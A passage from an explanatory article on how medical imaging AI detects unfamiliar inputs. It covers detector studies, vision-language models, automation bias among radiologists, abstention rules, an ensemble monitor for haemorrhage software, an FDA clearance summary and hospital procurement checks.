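Most detectors did worse when the colours differed. The average AUROC fell by 0.071 for detectors based on features and by 0.015 for those based on the classifier's confidence. The Mahalanobis distance, a feature-based detector, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. The pattern remained when the researchers recoloured the charts digitally, so other differences between the photographs didn't cause it.

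The researchers then reversed the effect in chest radiographs. Enlarged hearts normally look bright, and with a network trained to recognise them, small bright squares pasted into the images were easier to detect than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the dark squares were easier to detect.

This may be because the lesions vary in colour. The features that respond to colour therefore vary a lot among familiar images, and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to changes in those features, as in the example of the two features with different standard deviations. Anthony and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.47) between how much a direction in feature space varied and how well it separated similar from dissimilar colours. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors, but varying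 the colours during training did not reliably narrow it.

Feature-based detectors lost more performance but started higher. The best of them had an AUROC of 0.970 on charts in lesion-like colours and 0.955 on charts in other colours. No confidence-based detector exceeded 0.77 on either. The best detectors of both types reached only about 0.75 on ink in dissimilar colours.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports that the researchers chose the best settings separately for each type of mark, which a hospital couldn't do for images it hasn't yet received. The settings greatly affect the results. When the Mahalanobis distance was taken from one particular layer, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. The medical tests also used only ink, charts and squares, so the size of the effect for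 an unseen disease is unknown.

### Models that learn from images and text

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. One encoder turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a phrase such as "a fundus image showing diabetic retinopathy", and training brings matching pairs together. To classify an image, the model compares its vector with the vectors of several phrases. If $c_j$ is the similarity between the image and phrase $j$, a standard familiarity score is

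$$s(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{c_j/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{c_m/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the score favours the best match. This is the highest softmax probability again, with similarities in place of logits.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the wider training of these models helps them flag unfamiliar images. For photographs of the retina, the listed answers were normal and diabetic retinopathy, and the unseen diagnoses were glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. For chest radiographs, the listed answers were normal and pneumonia, and the unseen diagnosis was COVID-19 pneumonia. For lung tissue, the listed answers were benign tissue and one type of cancer, and the unseen diagnosis was another type of cancer. The tests also included 300 everyday photographs.

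The table shows the AUROC for unseen diagnoses and then for everyday photographs.

| Method | Retina (FLAIR) | Chest (UniMedCLIP) | Lung tissue (QuiltNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 0.539 / 0.764 | 0.537 / 0.629 | 0.559 / 0.519 |
| Standard score with detailed phrases | 0.667 / 0.824 | 0.711 / 0.351 | 0.630 / 0.593 |
| Detailed phrases and extra training | 0.741 / 0.883 | 0.779 / 0.442 | 0.695 / 0.667 |

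The detailed phrases describe the lesion, the body part and the type of image as well as the disease. Ju and colleagues generated them with a language model and had clinicians check them. The extra training used 50 labelled images per class.

Together, these steps raised the AUROC for unseen diagnoses from near chance to between 0.70 and 0.78, which still leaves many errors. They also made UniMedCLIP worse at detecting everyday photographs. With another version of the phrases, its AUROC on photographs was only 0.133, meaning it ranked a photograph as more familiar than a medical image about 87% of the time. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models put nearly all photographs in one class, with high confidence. A general-purpose model failed to classify the medical images but separated them from photographs with an AUROC of 0.99.

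In the conference's published reviews of Ju and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called the improvements incremental and not universal, and a senior reviewer who recommended acceptance thought the paper somewhat overstated its claims. The researchers replied that the trouble with photographs came from the models' specialised medical training and that photographs matter less in a clinic.

*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a method for detecting unknown diseases that resemble known ones. The method combines visual information from several levels of detail and trains on artificially created difficult examples. Lai, Lu and colleagues report better detection than existing methods on three public medical datasets.

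### Whether unseen diseases are still harder to detect

In 2020, unrelated images were much easier to detect than unseen diseases. The later results support this in part:

| Test | Detectors that did better on clearly unrelated images than on similar ones |
|---|---|
| OpenMIBOOD, tissue slides | 24 of 24 |
| OpenMIBOOD, brain MRI | 22 of 24 |
| OpenMIBOOD, surgical video | 5 of 24 |
| Ju and colleagues, retina | 10 of 11 |
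| Ju and colleagues, chest | 3 of 11 |
| Ju and colleagues, lung tissue | 6 of 11 |

Detectors are also better at flagging unrelated images than similar ones for tissue slides, brain MRI and the retina, but this doesn't hold for every type of image. The exceptions mostly come from detectors doing badly on unrelated images. On surgical video, for example, using the classifier's highest probability as the detection score gave an AUROC of 0.502 for similar images and 0.325 for unrelated images of polyps and eye surgery. Unseen diseases remain difficult to detect when the images otherwise match the training data. The best AUROC for unseen diagnoses in Ju and colleagues' study was 0.779, and the higher figures in OpenMIBOOD may be due in large part to changes of scanner.

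A feature-based detector or training with varied outliers may well enable the stroke model to flag a knee radiograph, but there is much less reason to trust either method to flag an image of a fractured skull.

### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that adjusting these methods will not fix the problem, because they don't measure whether an image came from a different source than the training images, which is what their users want to know. Confidence scores measure uncertainty about the label, and feature distances measure how unusual an image's features are in a network trained only to separate the listed classes.

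One study estimated how much of the error is unavoidable by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, an advantage a detector wouldn't normally have. The classifier still confused some of them. Even with features from the largest network tested, which was trained on a vast collection of internet images, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of photographs. Combining feature distances with confidence did not consistently improve detection, since both use the same features.

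An imperfect measure may often be good enough. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't directly measure whether a radiograph shows a chest, but it separated chests from other body parts with an AUROC of 0.982. The imperfection matters most when an unfamiliar image differs only in a feature that the network had no reason to learn for the listed classes, such as a skull fracture. For unrelated images, a hospital can also verify the body part directly with the header and anatomy checks described earlier.

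Another reply is that a doctor doesn't need to know where an image came from. A stroke model may still correctly read a head CT from a new scanner, in which case flagging the scan would only cause delay. In Anthony and colleagues' study, how much an ink colour reduced accuracy was only weakly related to how easily the Mahalanobis distance detected it (correlation 0.39). Purple ink reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points, although it was one of the dissimilar colours that detectors tend to miss.

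Li and colleagues largely accept this point. They recommend first deciding whether a model should work despite a change in its inputs or detect the change, because the two aims conflict. For example, the better developers train a stroke model to give the same answer on different scanners, the less useful its outputs are for detecting a change of scanner. They consider an extra class the most natural remedy for unseen classes, but only if developers choose its examples carefully and those examples share some structure. Skull fractures might meet that condition, but a class for everything that isn't a stroke would not.

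### Limits on what can be learned

A more abstract objection comes from learning theory, which studies what any procedure could learn from examples. In its standard framework, a task is learnable if some procedure, given enough examples, will very probably come close to the best possible performance. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derive a condition that OOD detection must meet to be learnable and prove that it is not learnable in several settings.

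In the earlier one-dimensional example, familiar values are centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. If both are equally common, the best detector flags every value above 1. If the unfamiliar values were centred on −2 instead, the best detector would flag every value below −1. The familiar values are the same in both cases, so even with an unlimited supply of them, we couldn't tell from them which detector is right.

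Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. A hospital, for instance, may know that its unfamiliar images will mostly show other body parts, which rules out many of the cases a general theorem has to cover. Their paper also gives theoretical support for several existing methods.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is more pessimistic than experience warrants. They distinguish between uniform learnability, where one fixed number of examples must be enough for every situation, and non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the situation. Several of the negative results become positive under the second definition, and Garov and Chaudhuri describe procedures that work in those cases. However, this definition is weaker,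 and a developer relying on it may not know how many examples a particular hospital would need.

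## What this means for clinical deployment

Many of the head CT products sold to hospitals do triage. The software analyses each new scan within a minute or two. If it finds a possible haemorrhage or stroke, it alerts a doctor or moves the scan up the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a wrong result can do harm by changing when or how carefully the radiologist reads it.

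### Delays on the worklist

When triage software wrongly flags a scan as urgent, other patients wait longer. Suppose 20 scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and the last is a knee CT whose header describes it as a head. If the software scores it as a haemorrhage and moves it to the front, the other 19 patients each wait five minutes longer. One such mistake rarely matters, but the delays from ordinary false alarms add up. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective multicentre study, the AI services wrongly flagged 12.65% of scans without a haemorrhage, compared with 0.17% for radiologists.

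A correct result can cause a delay too. The man with the fractured skull has no haemorrhage, so flagged scans go ahead of his, whether the flags are right or wrong. If three flagged scans arrive while he is waiting, the software adds 15 minutes to his wait. Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Algorithmic Uncertainty into a Clinical Machine Deep Learning Algorithm*, warn that a haemorrhage tool could also delay a patient with a large tumour that is forcing brain tissue out of place. The software has classified both patients correctly, so a study of its accuracy would not count the delay.

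### How radiologists respond to wrong results

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

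| Readers' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, and 30% of the later ones were wrong. A rating off by one category is also a smaller error than a missed cancer.

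Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that radiologists in an eye-tracking study of mammography by Taib and colleagues coped well when the AI flagged something harmless, but that a false "clean" result may be the riskiest kind of error because it can reduce the effort they put into searching the image. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the same question, also links the AI's false negatives to worse reader performance. The measured change in gaze was small. On images with a false alarm, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds on average, compared with 0.56 seconds without AI.

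AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' advice that vendors prioritize reducing false negatives without adding prompts, because more prompts meant longer reading times. Lowering an existing model's threshold reduces false negatives only by flagging more images, so following this advice requires a better model.

A wrong score can also affect treatment when the reader interprets the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with trainee doctors. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI risk estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate.

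Radiologists who use an AI tool for detecting intracranial haemorrhage say they are sceptical of it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and about a third thought the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits.

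The survey and the experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. The surveyed radiologists had worked with a tool that often raised false alarms, while Dratsch and colleagues' readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. People may also be poor judges of how much a suggestion influences them. If a radiologist sees the AI result before forming a first impression, the result could shape that impression, and the radiologist would then notice no conflict between the two.

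All three experiments used breast images, and the wrong advice was about the question the readers were answering. A "no haemorrhage" result for the man with the fractured skull is correct advice about a different question. It might do less harm than wrong advice, since a radiologist should check the bones anyway, or it might do more, since nothing in the scan contradicts it and gives the reader a reason to be suspicious.

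### How many warnings would be right

A hospital could add a detector that warns when a study is out of scope, meaning that it shows the wrong body part or a diagnosis the model can't report. Suppose the hospital sends 10,000 studies a month to the software, 1% of them are out of scope, and the detector catches 95% of these while falsely flagging 5% of the rest. The detector then flags 95 of the 100 out-of-scope studies and misses five. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 in-scope studies, so only 95 of its 590 flags are correct.

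In general, if $\pi$ is the share of studies that are out of scope, $s$ the share of these that the detector catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

The result depends heavily on $\pi$, which most hospitals don't know:

| Out-of-scope studies | Caught | False alarms | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
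| 1,000 (10%) | 950 | 450 | 1,400 | 68% |
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 495 | 590 | 16% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9.5 | 499.5 | 509 | 2% |

Misrouted knee images may well be as rare as in the last row, but unlisted diagnoses are more common. In Yoon and colleagues' study, 33 of 857 patients (4%) had a recent or possibly recent infarct, which is an unlisted diagnosis for a tool that only looks for bleeding.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more out-of-scope studies through. If the familiarity scores of suitable and out-of-scope studies follow two bell curves of equal width, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% means the detector misses 17 of the 100 out-of-scope studies instead of 5. It now raises 182 flags, of which 46% are correct.

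Catching 95% at a 5% false alarm rate is also difficult, because with the same two bell curves it requires an AUROC of 0.99. That may be realistic for images of another body part, but the best AUROC for unseen diagnoses in the tests by Ju and colleagues was 0.779. At the same 5% false alarm rate, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 29 of 100 unlisted diagnoses and still raise 495 false alarms.

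The harm from false alarms depends on what the software does with a flagged scan. If it withholds its result and leaves the scan in the ordinary queue, patients with a haemorrhage lose their priority. Suppose one in ten suitable scans shows a haemorrhage. About 50 of the 495 falsely flagged patients would then be delayed in this way. If a flag instead sends the scan straight to a radiologist, those 50 patients keep their priority, but a radiologist has about 20 extra scans to look at promptly every day.

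### A tool that can answer "no prediction"

Abstention means that the software returns no diagnosis and leaves the case to a person. Yoon and colleagues tested a simple form of it on 1,000 consecutive head CTs assigned to the emergency radiologists at their hospital. Their software averages the outputs of four networks to give each slice of a scan a haemorrhage score between 0 and 1. It then applies these rules:

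- If at least three slices score 0.9 or more, the scan is positive.
- If no more than one slice scores above 0.6, the scan is negative.
- For any other scan, the software returns "no prediction".

A scan with four slices at 0.93 is therefore positive, and one with two slices at 0.7 and the rest near zero gets no prediction. A scan with a single slice at 0.95 is negative if the others are below 0.6. This protects against false positives from a stray artefact, but it could also hide a bleed confined to one slice. Yoon and colleagues chose the rules after looking at a month of earlier scans, and they say other thresholds might work better.

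They compared the results with the radiologists' reports and counted a scan as urgent if it showed a haemorrhage or any other urgent abnormality inside the skull except a recent infarct.

| | Positive | No prediction | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 103 | 168 | 729 |
| Urgent scans | 94 (91%) | 54 (32%) | 43 (6%) |
| Admitted to hospital | 75% | 53% | 43% |
| Needed a neurosurgical procedure | 35% | 12% | 4% |
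| Died within 30 days | 10% | 9% | 3% |

The "no prediction" group is clearly different from the negative group. About one scan in three was urgent, and patients died nearly as often as in the positive group. Another 31% of scans showed artefacts or the effects of surgery, and 29% were normal. It would be a serious mistake for a hospital to treat "no prediction" as "probably fine", and Yoon and colleagues recommend that someone trained to read head CTs review such scans immediately.

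The software abstained on 17% of scans and still missed some urgent ones. Of the 191 urgent scans, it called 49% positive, abstained on 28% and called 23% negative. The paper gives the total number of misses as both 43 and 41. Nearly all were very small bleeds, but two were masses in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, that partly blocked one of the brain's fluid spaces.

The networks had learned only from scans labelled for bleeding, so those two masses were unlisted diagnoses. Several abnormalities that the software flagged as positive were also unlisted, including an infection, a widespread swelling of the brain and a large tangle of abnormal blood vessels. Over 10% of the positive scans showed a mass, or a lesion pressing on the brain, without bleeding. Yoon and colleagues think the networks had learned features that haemorrhages share with other abnormalities. This is the feature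 overlap described earlier, but here it helped the patients, because the software's stated purpose was only to find urgent scans and it did not label these abnormalities as haemorrhages.

Infarcts, an unlisted diagnosis, did not make the software more likely to abstain. It abstained on five of the scans from the 33 patients with infarcts (15%), close to its rate for all scans, and classified the other 28 as negative. Early infarcts are often invisible on CT even to specialists, as Yoon and colleagues point out, so no rule based on the same scans could have caught them all.

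The rules use only the haemorrhage scores, so they can flag an unfamiliar image only if its scores fall in the middle range. They would classify a knee CT as positive if three slices scored above 0.9, and as negative if every slice scored low. To withhold those answers, a hospital needs the header, pixel or anatomy checks described earlier. Yoon and colleagues ran their software without showing anyone the results, so the study didn't test whether the three answers help doctors in practice.

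### Five more models as a second opinion

Hospitals usually can't see inside a commercial model, which rules out any detector that needs its logits or features. Researchers at Stanford designed the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) to work without them, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025. They trained five networks to detect haemorrhage in the same scan that the commercial product analyses, and the EMM counts how many agree with the product's answer. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues explain in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) that agreement ranges from 0% to 100%, and that the radiologist learns whether to place more, similar or less confidence in the product's answer.

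The team tested the EMM on more than 2,900 head CTs, using it to monitor an open-source model and a product cleared for sale by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that the EMM supported greater confidence in more than half of the cases and failed to detect a wrong answer in 4%.

The EMM's benefit depended on the product's answer. *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* (Carey) reports that when the product's answer was a haemorrhage, the EMM raised accuracy by up to 38.57% and marked a correct answer as doubtful in under 1% of cases. The 38.57% is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 60% to 83%. Accuracy here is essentially the share of positive answers that are right, which leaves plenty of room for improvement where haemorrhages are rare. With the AI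 sensitivity of 95.91% and false positive rate of 12.65% from the emergency study, 76% of positive answers would be right if 30% of patients had a haemorrhage, but only 29% if 5% did.

Negative answers had less room for improvement because they were already right 93% of the time when 15% of patients had a haemorrhage, and 98% of the time when 5% did. Fang and colleagues found that when haemorrhage was rare, the false alarms often outweighed the improvement. The EMM is therefore least useful for confident negative answers in an outpatient clinic, where most answers are negative.

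All five submodels were trained to detect haemorrhage, as was the product they monitor. If the man's scan shows a fracture and no bleeding, the product and the submodels should all output "no haemorrhage". The EMM would then report 100% agreement and suggest more confidence in the result. This is right about haemorrhage, but a radiologist who sees a green light beside the scan may take it to apply to the whole head.

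Like the ensemble members described earlier, the submodels may share mistakes. Suppose each of five models is wrong on 10% of scans. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on one scan in 100,000. But if 1% of scans contain something that all five misclassify, such as a calcified spot that looks like blood, they will be wrong together on at least one scan in 100. Fang and colleagues used five different network designs, which probably reduces shared errors but cannot eliminate them. When the EMM failed, the scan usually showed an extremely subtle haemorrhage or something that closely resembled one.

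The submodels might disagree about a knee CT, or they might all find no haemorrhage in it. The published results concern errors on head CTs, and Fang and colleagues treat flawed input data and poor image quality as separate problems that also need oversight. A hospital that wants the EMM to catch misrouted scans would have to test it on such scans. The EMM also requires labelled scans for every new use, though training on 25% of the data (4,592 patients) gave nearly the full benefit.

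### Reading an intended-use statement

Before a company can sell a triage product in the United States, it normally has to show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, including the intended use. It cleared one such product, Methinks NCCT Stroke, on 16 June 2025 (K250685; FDA, 2025). NCCT stands for non-contrast CT, here a head CT taken without injecting dye.

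According to the statement, the software flags suspected haemorrhages and suspected blockages of certain large arteries supplying the brain. It is for adults only and runs alongside the usual reading of the scan, and trained physicians remain responsible for reviewing the full images. The software is "not intended to be a rule-out device". If it gives no alert for a blocked artery, doctors should not conclude that the arteries are open, and every patient should have CT angiography, a scan with injected dye that shows the blood vessels.

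This statement is careful, but it has gaps that a hospital should notice. The detailed warning about missing alerts covers only blocked arteries. The general sentence about ruling out presumably covers haemorrhage too, but the statement gives no equivalent instruction for a patient without a haemorrhage alert. It doesn't mention fractures or tumours. It names the correct input, a non-contrast head CT, but doesn't describe what the software does with any other input.

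The product's name could also mislead, because the software isn't designed to flag the many ischaemic strokes that don't involve the listed large arteries. The full test results, in a copy of the clearance file hosted by the consultancy Innolitics, include 62 scans with acute ischaemia but no large blockage. The software correctly gave no blocked-artery alert for 49 of them, although those patients did have an acute problem with the blood supply to the brain.

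The tests cover the listed findings fairly well. The software detected 94.7% of 132 haemorrhages and falsely flagged only one of 226 scans without a haemorrhage. It detected 76.4% of 110 cases of blocked arteries and correctly gave no alert for 91.1% of 225 cases without a blockage. However, it found only 14 of 33 blockages in patients whose brain tissue still showed no damage, which supports the warning against using it to rule out a blockage.

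The evidence on unlisted diagnoses is thin. The test of artery alerts included only two patients with tumours, and the software gave a false alert for one of them. The confidence interval for its accuracy on tumours runs from 1.3% to 98.7%, so the test gives almost no information about tumours. The published tables have no row for skull fractures, but they include three cases of extradural haemorrhage, which often accompanies a fracture. The software found all three, though its true detection rate could be as low as 29%.

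The summary also describes Rapid NCCT Stroke, the older product to which Methinks was equivalent. Its entry lists exclusions, such as scans with excessive motion and patients with very thin or absent ventricles, and gives 0.4 ml as the smallest haemorrhage the product reliably detects. The Methinks entry has no such list. The user manual may contain one, so a purchaser should ask for it as well as the public summary.

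### What the US rules require

The regulation for triage software, 21 CFR 892.2080, limits the harm a wrong answer can do. The software may not remove scans from the reading queue, and it must run alongside the standard of care, which remains the default for every patient. A scan that the software wrongly fails to flag therefore stays in the queue and is delayed only when other scans move ahead of it.

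The same regulation requires the manufacturer to describe the patients the software is for, the scanners and protocols it works with, and the requirements for input images. The labelling must also include situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. A hospital can therefore expect written limits, but the regulation doesn't require the software to check whether an image falls within them.

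The manufacturer must also test the software on enough cases from important groups, including patients with associated diseases, to estimate its performance in each group. Read strictly, this requirement would cover tumours and fractures in a head CT product. The Methinks file includes only two tumours, which suggests that the FDA accepts much less in practice, at least for diagnoses the software doesn't claim to find.

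These rules mainly concern evidence gathered before a product goes on sale. Larson, one of the EMM's developers, told Carey that evaluation before sale is poorly matched to what happens after deployment. Fang and colleagues note that regulators now put more weight on a device's whole lifetime, including its performance in hospitals. As of May 2026, however, they found few guidelines on how software should report its confidence in real time. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor performance as a condition of deployment. They also suggest adding this monitoring to the AI accreditation process that the American College of Radiology is developing.

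### What a hospital can ask for

Since the rules leave these gaps, a hospital has to raise them with the vendor before it signs a contract. It can ask for results on images the software should refuse and on diagnoses it can't report, with the number of cases in each group. For a stroke tool, the cases should include CTs of other body parts mislabelled as head CTs, MRI slices, head CTs with faulty brightness values, and scans showing skull fractures, tumours or recent surgery.

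Even a small test can be useful. If the software rejects all of 59 randomly chosen knee CTs, the hospital can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 5% of such scans. With 299 scans and no failures, the limit drops to 1%. Rejection is the wrong test for scans that show fractures or tumours, because the software should still check them for bleeding. For these, the hospital needs to know how often the software produces an alert and what the doctor sees when it doesn't.

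The display deserves as much attention as the model. With software that only sends alerts, the absence of an alert can mean that it found no haemorrhage, that it refused the scan or that the scan never arrived. A doctor can't tell these apart, and the last two are not evidence about the patient. A separate message for each outcome would solve this:

| What happened | Suggested message |
|---|---|
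| High haemorrhage score | Possible haemorrhage. Review now. |
| Low haemorrhage score | No haemorrhage detected. Fractures, tumours and infarcts not assessed. |
| Score between the thresholds | No prediction. Review promptly. |
| Failed input check | Not analysed. This may not be a head CT. |
| No scan received | No AI result for this patient. |

The message for a low score should not contain the word "normal" or a figure such as "97% confidence", because a hurried reader could easily take either as confidence that the patient is well.

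The hospital should also keep a log. For each scan, the software can record the header fields, every input check result, the score, the model version and the message the doctor saw. Staff can compare these records with the radiologists' final reports. If reports that mention a fracture or a tumour often follow a "no haemorrhage" result, the hospital can compare those patients' waiting times with waiting times from before the software was installed.

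Running the software for a trial period without showing its results lets the hospital start the log before any patient is at risk. The trial also provides a local estimate of $\pi$, the share of out-of-scope studies, which the alarm calculations depend on. One month may not be long enough. If 0.1% of 10,000 monthly studies show the wrong body part, the hospital should expect about ten, but chance alone could easily make it five or fifteen. A log of rejected scans contains only the out-of-scope studies that the software caught, so staff also have to look for them among the scans that raised no alarm, for instance by searching the final reports for body parts other than the head.
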